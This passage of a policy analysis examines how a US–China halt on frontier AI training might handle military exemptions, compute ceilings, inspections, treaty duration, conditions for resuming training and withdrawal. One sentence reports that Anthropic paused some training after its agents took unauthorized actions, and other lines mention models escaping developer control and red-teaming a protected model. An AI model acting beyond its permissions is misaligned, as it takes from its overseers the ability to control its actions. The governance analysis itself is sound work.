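The Court held that France had very wide discretion but had to show that its reasons were of a kind the convention allowed. The investigating judge in Paris had refused to hand over the file because it contained intelligence documents, and the Court accepted this without seeing the file. It also accepted France's explanation that the documents ran through the whole file, so removing a few pages would not have helped. Keith observed in *Declaration of Judge Keith* that the Court's treatment of these reasons showed how limited its power of review was.

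France did lose on one point, because its letter refusing Djibouti's request gave no reasons. The Court said that merely citing the exception would not have been enough. A short explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and may help the other state change its request. But France could still rely on the exception, because the convention did not make giving reasons a condition of using it. Djibouti's only remedy was the Court's statement that France had broken its duty to give reasons.

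A halt agreement could close that gap by stating in one sentence that an exception has no effect until the state invoking it has given its reasons in writing. The agreement would also have to name someone to review those reasons. France had agreed to let the International Court of Justice hear this case, but neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction.

### Military exemptions in arms control and AI law

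Nuclear safeguards agreements contain a military exemption with some supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, but not from using nuclear energy for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. The standard safeguards agreement therefore allows a state to remove nuclear material from inspection for such a use. The state must promise not to make weapons from the material, agree with the International Atomic Energy Agency on when inspections will stop and resume, and keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The agency has no right to approve the military project or to learn its secrets.

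Nobody used this clause for half a century. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear submarines in the 1980s but cancelled it. Brazil, which is building its own submarine, opened formal talks with the agency in 2022. Australia followed in 2023, after agreeing to acquire submarines with American and British help. The Australian submarines' reactors will run on weapons-grade uranium, and China objects that Australia is exploiting a loophole. The three partners answer that the fuel will arrive in welded units that Australia will not open, and that Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel.

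The nuclear clause is a useful precedent because it makes a state account for material even while its use is secret. A similar clause for AI would give much weaker protection. Inspectors who get a sealed reactor back after thirty years can check whether uranium is missing. If chips came back from a secret site, inspectors could count them but would not know what models the chips had trained, and the state could have copied those models many times.

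The United States made its own exception to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention does not let a member refuse a challenge inspection, but the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement it allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis, a limit the Senate had already demanded when it consented to ratification in 1997. Even if no president uses the power to refuse, any other government that wants to turn inspectors away can cite the American example.

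The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does cover systems sold for both civilian and military use. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence. It also lets parties leave out activities that protect national security, on the understanding that these still respect human rights law and democratic institutions.

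These exclusions are easier to justify in laws mainly about product safety and individual rights. The EU also had little power to narrow them, because its member states keep responsibility for their own national security. A halt has a different purpose, and if a model is dangerous because people may lose control of it, it is just as dangerous when an army trains it.

### Military AI in the two drafts and the Shenzhen understanding

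The limits in the MIRI draft, as Scher and colleagues summarise them, depend on the amount of computation and the number of chips, regardless of who owns the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. Taken literally, this would bring nearly every serious military data centre under monitoring.

The conditional treaty also selects models by the computation used to train them. Scholefield and colleagues are concerned with weapons mainly because malicious users might build them with AI. One of the proposals they review, by Robert Trager and others, covers only civilian AI. If governments added that restriction to the conditional treaty, its auditors would have no right to examine a defence ministry's models.

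The text should state expressly that the limit covers military AI training runs. A limit that does not mention armed forces ought to apply to them too, but a government whose military project was at risk would have a strong motive to argue that the parties never meant to include it, and it could point to the European exclusions.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November leaves unclear which military uses of AI require human involvement. In remarks carried by AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would let AI act alone in smaller operations. No published text shows which version is correct.

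Both versions concern how armed forces use AI, while a halt concerns whether anyone trains a more capable model. A country could have an officer approve every strike and still train larger military models each month, or it could stop all training and let an existing model choose targets. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI. The two leaders' willingness to discuss military AI is encouraging, but neither has offered to limit its development.

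### How an exemption could defeat a halt

Developers can use the same chips to train a chatbot or a system for planning military operations, and one general-purpose model may be able to do both. With 25,000 H100s, a defence ministry could complete a training run a hundred times the MIRI limit in about three months. It could hire an AI company to do the work instead of employing its own researchers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Under a broad military exemption, a contract like that could allow a company to continue frontier training.

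The exemption would also undermine the inspection of civilian sites. If a country could move chips to military sites without declaring them, inspectors who found 10,000 chips missing could not tell whether the army had them or a company had hidden them. The other country would have to plan for the worst and would probably expand its own military AI training. The agreement might then be worse than none, because AI development would have stopped where outsiders can see some of it and continued where they can see almost nothing.

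Governments still have serious reasons to want an exemption. They must defend their people against states that have not joined and against criminals who already have powerful models, and they may doubt that a rival will comply. The 2019 trade panel observed that exceptions give members the flexibility they need for an agreement to be accepted as widely as possible. It also reviewed past uses of the emergency clause and found that most involved armed conflict or acute crises. So for decades governments seldom abused the clause, even though many believed they could decide for themselves when it applied.

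That record is only mildly reassuring, because a country gains little by abusing the trade clause. A steel tariff also raises costs for its own manufacturers, whereas secret training during a halt could give it a lasting military lead. Armed forces also need an exemption less than they may claim. During a halt they could keep using existing models for intelligence, logistics and network defence, and small specialised models would fall below the limit.

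The political objection is harder to answer. The United States would not let outsiders judge its security claims about steel, so it is very unlikely to let them judge its claims about frontier AI, and China will probably be no more willing. Drafters should assume that nobody will be able to overrule a government that says its security is at stake, and look for exceptions that would still do limited harm.

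### Narrower forms

| Form | What it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of uses | Training for named tasks, such as analysing sonar or detecting missile launches | Inspectors have to see the model to know what it is for |
| Compute ceiling | Any secret work up to a fixed amount | The ceiling becomes too generous as algorithms improve |
| Notice with reasons | A departure from a duty after a written explanation | A government can give a false or empty reason |
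| Review by cleared inspectors | Secret work that a few vetted people may examine | Both countries have to trust the same people |
| Loss of reciprocal duties | A departure that releases the other parties from something in return | The response may restart the race |

A compute ceiling depends least on trust, because the parties can enforce it by limiting the hardware. Running at half their maximum speed, 64 H100s in a closed military site would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. The army therefore could not exceed the sample clause's limit for a new model during that year, whatever it did inside. Inspectors could count the chips as they were installed, watch the exits and read the electricity meter without seeing the work. This site would draw roughly 100 kilowatts, while one with 25,000 chips would need more than 30 megawatts.

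Such a site would still be useful, because in about five weeks it could give an existing model 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on secret data, the most that the sample clause allows. But one ceiling would have to cover all of a country's closed sites, or the country could get around it by building more. The ceiling would also have to fall with the general limit. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the ceiling would fall from 64 chips to about 11 after one year and fewer than two after two years. It could therefore protect secret work for only a year or two.

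Armies also need large numbers of chips to run existing models, and those chips could be used for training. Cleared inspectors could help prevent this without reading military plans. Before a site opened, they could confirm that its chips were in small groups with slow connections, which hampers large training runs. They could return occasionally to check the cables. The host government would still have to let in people whom its rival trusted, so both countries could vet a list of specialists from third countries in advance, and each could choose inspectors from it.

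A closed list is less reliable on its own. Analysing sonar needs only a specialised model that can do little else, so it would be fairly safe to include. Cyber defence is more difficult because a model that can find flaws in a country's own software can find them in everyone else's, and a developer could justify training almost any advanced model as necessary for defence. The list should therefore include only tasks that a specialised model can do, and even those should count towards the ceiling.

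Written notice takes little effort and would strengthen all the other forms. Before departing from a duty it could not perform, a state would have to name the duty, the site, the reason and an end date. A vetted panel could check whether the reason was plausible, as the 2019 trade panel did, without deciding whether the action was necessary. A false reason might still pass, but officials would have to sign it, and repeated notices about the same site would help the other party decide where to look.

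The last form is the closest to the American idea of rebalancing. In trade, if one country raises a tariff, another can raise one too, and both can remove them later. In a halt, the matching response to one country's training would be to let the other train too. The threat might deter a government, but carrying it out would produce two dangerous models instead of one. The response should therefore affect something other than the halt. The other parties could suspend the first country's access to imported chips and shared AI services, or its vote in the council, while remaining bound by the halt themselves.

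The duty to stop large training runs needs more protection from exceptions than the duty to allow inspections. The agreement could safely let a government decide for itself when to withhold a document or delay a visit, as long as it set a default for what follows. Any chips the government refused to show would count as unverified and have to be off during a halt, unless they were at a site that inspectors had already approved. The duty to stop training has no comparable default, because a government that breaks it may end up with a finished model. That duty should have no exception beyond the ceiling. A government that could not accept this could still use any right of withdrawal in the agreement, but it would have to leave openly.

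### Why the term cannot wait

Postponing a decision on military AI would leave the inventory unfinished. Each country has to declare its chips and sites before the agreement enters into force, and it cannot know what to declare until it knows which ones are exempt. If governments decided on exemptions only at activation, uncounted chips might already have spent years in military sites. It would then be almost impossible to work out how many there had been or what they had been used to train.

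The bargaining would also get harder. A government that has no large military training project today can accept a ceiling without giving up anything it already has. Once it has spent billions on one, its generals will ask for an exemption large enough to cover it, much as countries at the Bonn and Marrakesh climate talks asked for forest credits after they had worked out their costs. That project might even cause the alarm that leads to a vote on activating the halt.

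If negotiators do not settle the scope of the security exception, legislators may do it for them. The US Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Congress then authorised the president to refuse inspections, although the treaty allows no such refusal. A similar American law on an AI halt would encourage China to pass its own. The two governments would do better to agree on a narrow exception and show it to the relevant legislators before signing. The signed text has to include the rule that military AI training counts under the halt, the first ceiling and the number of closed sites. A standing body can handle the list of specialised uses, the names of the vetted inspectors and later reductions in the ceiling.

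## Setting how long the halt lasts and how states leave it

A standby halt agreement needs one time limit for the agreement itself and another for any halt the parties activate. The agreement can safely have a long life, because its early duties are fairly light and an end date might fall just before the first real alarm. An activated halt is harder to time. Ending it too early may let developers build a model as dangerous as the one that caused the alarm, while ending it too late needlessly denies people the benefits of better AI.

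A halt can also end successfully, when the parties decide together that training is safe again, or fail, when one of them leaves while the danger remains. The agreement therefore needs relaxation conditions, which loosen or end the limits on training once the parties have met them, and a withdrawal clause with a notice period.

A company that pauses alone doesn't have to agree with anyone on how long the pause lasts or how it ends. Anthropic stopped some training and cybersecurity tests for a time this year after its agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and it could decide for itself when to resume. It also had a commercial reason not to wait too long. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a more capable competitor.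 Governments would feel the same pressure during a halt, and they would not trust one another to decide alone that the danger had passed.

### A fixed term as a way to learn

Governments often give treaties an end date. In the random sample described in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's book, over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental agreements had one. According to figures from Koremenos cited in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, about half of security treaties also have an end date, with an average term of five years.

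Koremenos's explanation, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), is that governments may not know how an agreement will divide the gains until they have lived under it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt is worth 100 a year to the United States and China together. Each expects to gain 50, but one will actually gain 80 and the other 20, and neither knows which. With no end date, each has an even chance of getting only 20 a year for as long as the halt lasts. With a five-year term, the loser gets 20 a year for five years, and the two then adjust the terms to restore the equal split. After that they know enough to continue indefinitely. The average gain is 50 either way, so a fixed term appeals only to governments that dislike the risk enough to negotiate twice to reduce it.

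Governments have more trouble learning what an agreement does when other factors also influence the results. Koremenos calls these factors noise. If Chinese AI companies lost customers in the second year of a halt, the cause might be the halt, American chip controls or a recession. A halt would involve a lot of noise, and the more there is, the less governments gain from a fixed term.

In this model, governments discover an agreement's effects only by using it. During the standby period they would learn how inspections work but very little about what they would lose by stopping, so the time until renegotiation should be counted from activation. The model leaves out changes in bargaining power between the two negotiations. This is a serious omission for a halt, because by the second negotiation one country may have moved far more of its chips into monitored sites than the other.

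A government may also leave the halt because of what it learns. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that favour one party, although neither knows which at the start, and that either can leave at any time. A party leaves when it becomes convinced that the agreement favours the other. A planned renegotiation gives that party a reason to stay, provided the date is not too far away.

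### Why the nuclear treaty got 25 years

Koremenos's main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed a treaty without an end date, but European governments objected, as Onderco recounts. German officials feared that their industry would fall behind. Switzerland doubted that anyone could make a permanent commitment in such a fast-moving field. Italy's delegate warned of an "iron corset" that might burst, and Italy proposed a renewable term with an easy exit at the end. The Soviet Union rejected the easy exit. Germany would have preferred five to ten years, but the negotiators settled on 25, perhaps because the nuclear age was then about 25 years old. The same reasoning would give a halt agreed today a term of about nine years, counting from the invention of the transformer in 2017.

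The allies' doubts had largely gone by 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States had given the allies military support and security guarantees, and some of their fears, such as the treaty obstructing European integration, had proved groundless. But many other states without nuclear weapons saw periodic renewal as their only leverage over the nuclear powers, according to the Acronym Institute. A majority vote would have been enough, but members wanted consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. They eventually made the treaty permanent without a vote, and the states that had wanted periodic renewal lost that leverage.

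The treaty had no rule for what would happen if the conference on its extension failed to decide. Some developing countries argued that the treaty would then expire automatically. Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* disputed this, citing the text and the negotiating history. An expert in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) calls the option of one more fixed term a death sentence, because the treaty would have expired at the end of it. A halt agreement could avoid both problems by stating what happens when a term ends without a decision.

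### Seven ways to decide that training is safe

Governments have much less experience writing conditions for success. Finke surveyed the agreements below and found that none included criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly set out how a single member could leave.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| START, on nuclear missiles and bombers | 15 years, with five-year extensions | 6 months |
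| Washington Naval Treaty | A minimum term, then until any party gave notice | 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then indefinite | 3 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | No end date | 1 year, after the first three years |
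| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | No end date | 1 year, after the first four years |

With so little precedent, Finke compared seven types of condition on four qualities. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can see that the parties have met it. The other two are how much national sovereignty the condition preserves and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. Finke considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

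| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
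| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. These scores are one researcher's judgement, but the difficulty is real. A date is easy to check but has no connection with the danger. A period without accidents is weak evidence of safety, because people would still be using the old models, and the next ones might behave differently. Somebody who wanted the halt to continue could even cause an accident on purpose. A single global project would end the race between companies, but if the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could prolong the halt by staying out.

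Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might reject the estimate because they are more or less cautious than the council, or more worried about unemployment than about rogue AI. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a system will stay within safe limits, or explaining a model's answers in terms of the concepts it uses internally.

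Such a list could easily be wrong. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, but nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. A treaty that used this result as its condition would have allowed larger training runs. When the developers then opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

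### Five years, or until it is safe

Finke recommends a halt that ends after five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. Finke does not choose any of the specific safety tests, but the conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke models this two-stage approach on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members promised to research the ozone layer and agreed on restrictions two years later in Montreal. Finke reverses the order, so that the restrictions apply at once and the conditions for lifting them come later.

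Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their draft has no end date. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. They argue that nobody knows how long this will take, and that leaders who have prepared for a long halt can still choose a shorter one.

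That is a good argument if the leaders can agree to stop. The MIRI draft requires consensus to end the halt, so either the United States or China could keep it in place indefinitely after the danger had passed, perhaps to hold the other back. Finke's proposal has the opposite weakness, because a government that wants to race can reject the conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the halt to expire.

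A known end date also lets developers prepare for it. Finke warns that companies expecting no renewal could spend the last years getting ready, and that the date would attract lobbying. Carlsmith has a related concern about "overhangs", progress that builds up and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. Suppose that during a five-year halt better algorithms make each operation 30 times as effective, and developers collect enough chips for runs ten times as large as before. The first run after the halt could be equivalent to one 300 times as large as the last run before it.

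The parties could reduce the shock by raising the limit gradually, as Finke envisages. If they let the effective size of runs triple at each step, they would need six steps to release everything in this example. With three months of testing at each step, this would take a year and a half. At the first step, runs could be only a tenth as large as before the halt, because better algorithms would more than make up the difference.

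### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

Both Finke and the MIRI drafters would let a state withdraw under a formula common in arms control. The state must decide that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. This test is self-judging, like the security exceptions in trade law.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many members do not recognise this withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea nevertheless tested a nuclear weapon in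 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was more orderly. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left six months later. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and hostile states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia called the decision a mistake but had no way to block it.

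The required reason therefore does little to restrain a determined government, so drafters should concentrate on the procedure. A state that suspends its notice should have to start the full period again. The agreement should also cover a government that expects an alarm and tries to leave before the halt is activated. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. Similarly, a notice given after a first AI alarm could take effect only after the vote on activation and, if a halt followed, at least a year after the halt began. No nuclear-armed state has joined the prohibition treaty, so it is doubtful whether a great power would accept such a rule.

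Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that lacks such a clause, unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it. But a great power could leave without notice. It might also refuse to join a treaty with no exit clause, since the clause insures members in case others leave or circumstances change. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) makes this point and adds that a long notice period protects the remaining members from sudden opportunism.

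### Is four months enough?

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast a country can build a data centre. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, might obtain enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a site for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site, which uses as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would take twelve. With four months' notice, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke notes that this notice period would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so it is shorter than most.

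This protects members from an outsider but does little to protect them from one another. If the United States or China left, it would already have its data centres and could start a large run on the day its notice expired. Finke also assumes a limit high enough to need a large data centre. At the sample clause's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 190 H100s, which would not need a gigawatt site, could complete a run within four months.

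Scher and colleagues propose twelve months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable, under supervision, its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could still sabotage or attack the project. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents orderly withdrawal as one way to avoid such a conflict. A small country might accept these terms, but a great power leaving to resume training would have no reason to dismantle its data centres first.

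A long notice period can still help by giving a government time to change its mind. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the waiting and notice periods delayed its exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. The next administration brought the country back 107 days later. Waiting was easy because the Paris Agreement lets countries set their own climate targets. It would be harder during a halt, because a government that felt threatened would have to keep its chips away from large training runs for the whole notice period.

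The parties could normally require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, but only four months' if the technical body confirmed that an outside country was building a site capable of breaking the limit. The limits and inspections would apply until the notice expired. This would preserve Finke's protection against outsiders without letting a member leave quickly just because it wanted to race.

### Deciding how to decide on resumption

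Conditions for safe resumption are the clearest example of a term that must wait, because negotiators do not yet know which danger will cause the halt. If a model had helped someone make a biological weapon, the parties would want stronger safeguards against misuse and better defences against disease. Neither would be enough if a model had escaped its developer's control. Researchers would also learn during the halt how much safety work they could do on models that were no longer changing.

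Carlsmith warns against stopping first and working out later how to approve further progress. If the halt does not hold everywhere for long, that question could become urgent very quickly. Governments can prepare by settling the approval procedure now.

| Question | Rule to agree before entry into force |
|---|---|
| Who proposes the conditions? | A standing body with experts nominated by both countries |
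| By when? | A draft every year during standby, and a full proposal within twelve months of activation |
| By what vote? | The United States and China must both approve the conditions and each increase in the limit |
| What if they disagree? | The halt continues, and the body makes a new proposal every six months |
| When do they review the whole halt? | After five years, and every two years after that |

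The body could start work as soon as the agreement entered into force, whereas Finke's organisation would begin only with the halt. The body's early drafts would probably be wrong, but governments would have several years to criticise them before anything depended on the answer.

Continuing the halt during a disagreement is safer than letting it lapse. The withdrawal clause makes this default easier to accept, because either country could leave after giving notice. But a government might hesitate to leave if it would take the blame for restarting the race, and its rival could exploit that hesitation by rejecting every proposal.

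To discourage that, a government that rejected a proposal would have to name the condition developers had not met and the evidence that would change its mind. If the standing body twice found that this evidence existed, the first increase in the limit would go ahead unless both countries objected. Later increases would still need both votes. The United States and China might refuse even this exception, but the first increase would carry less risk for them than any later one.
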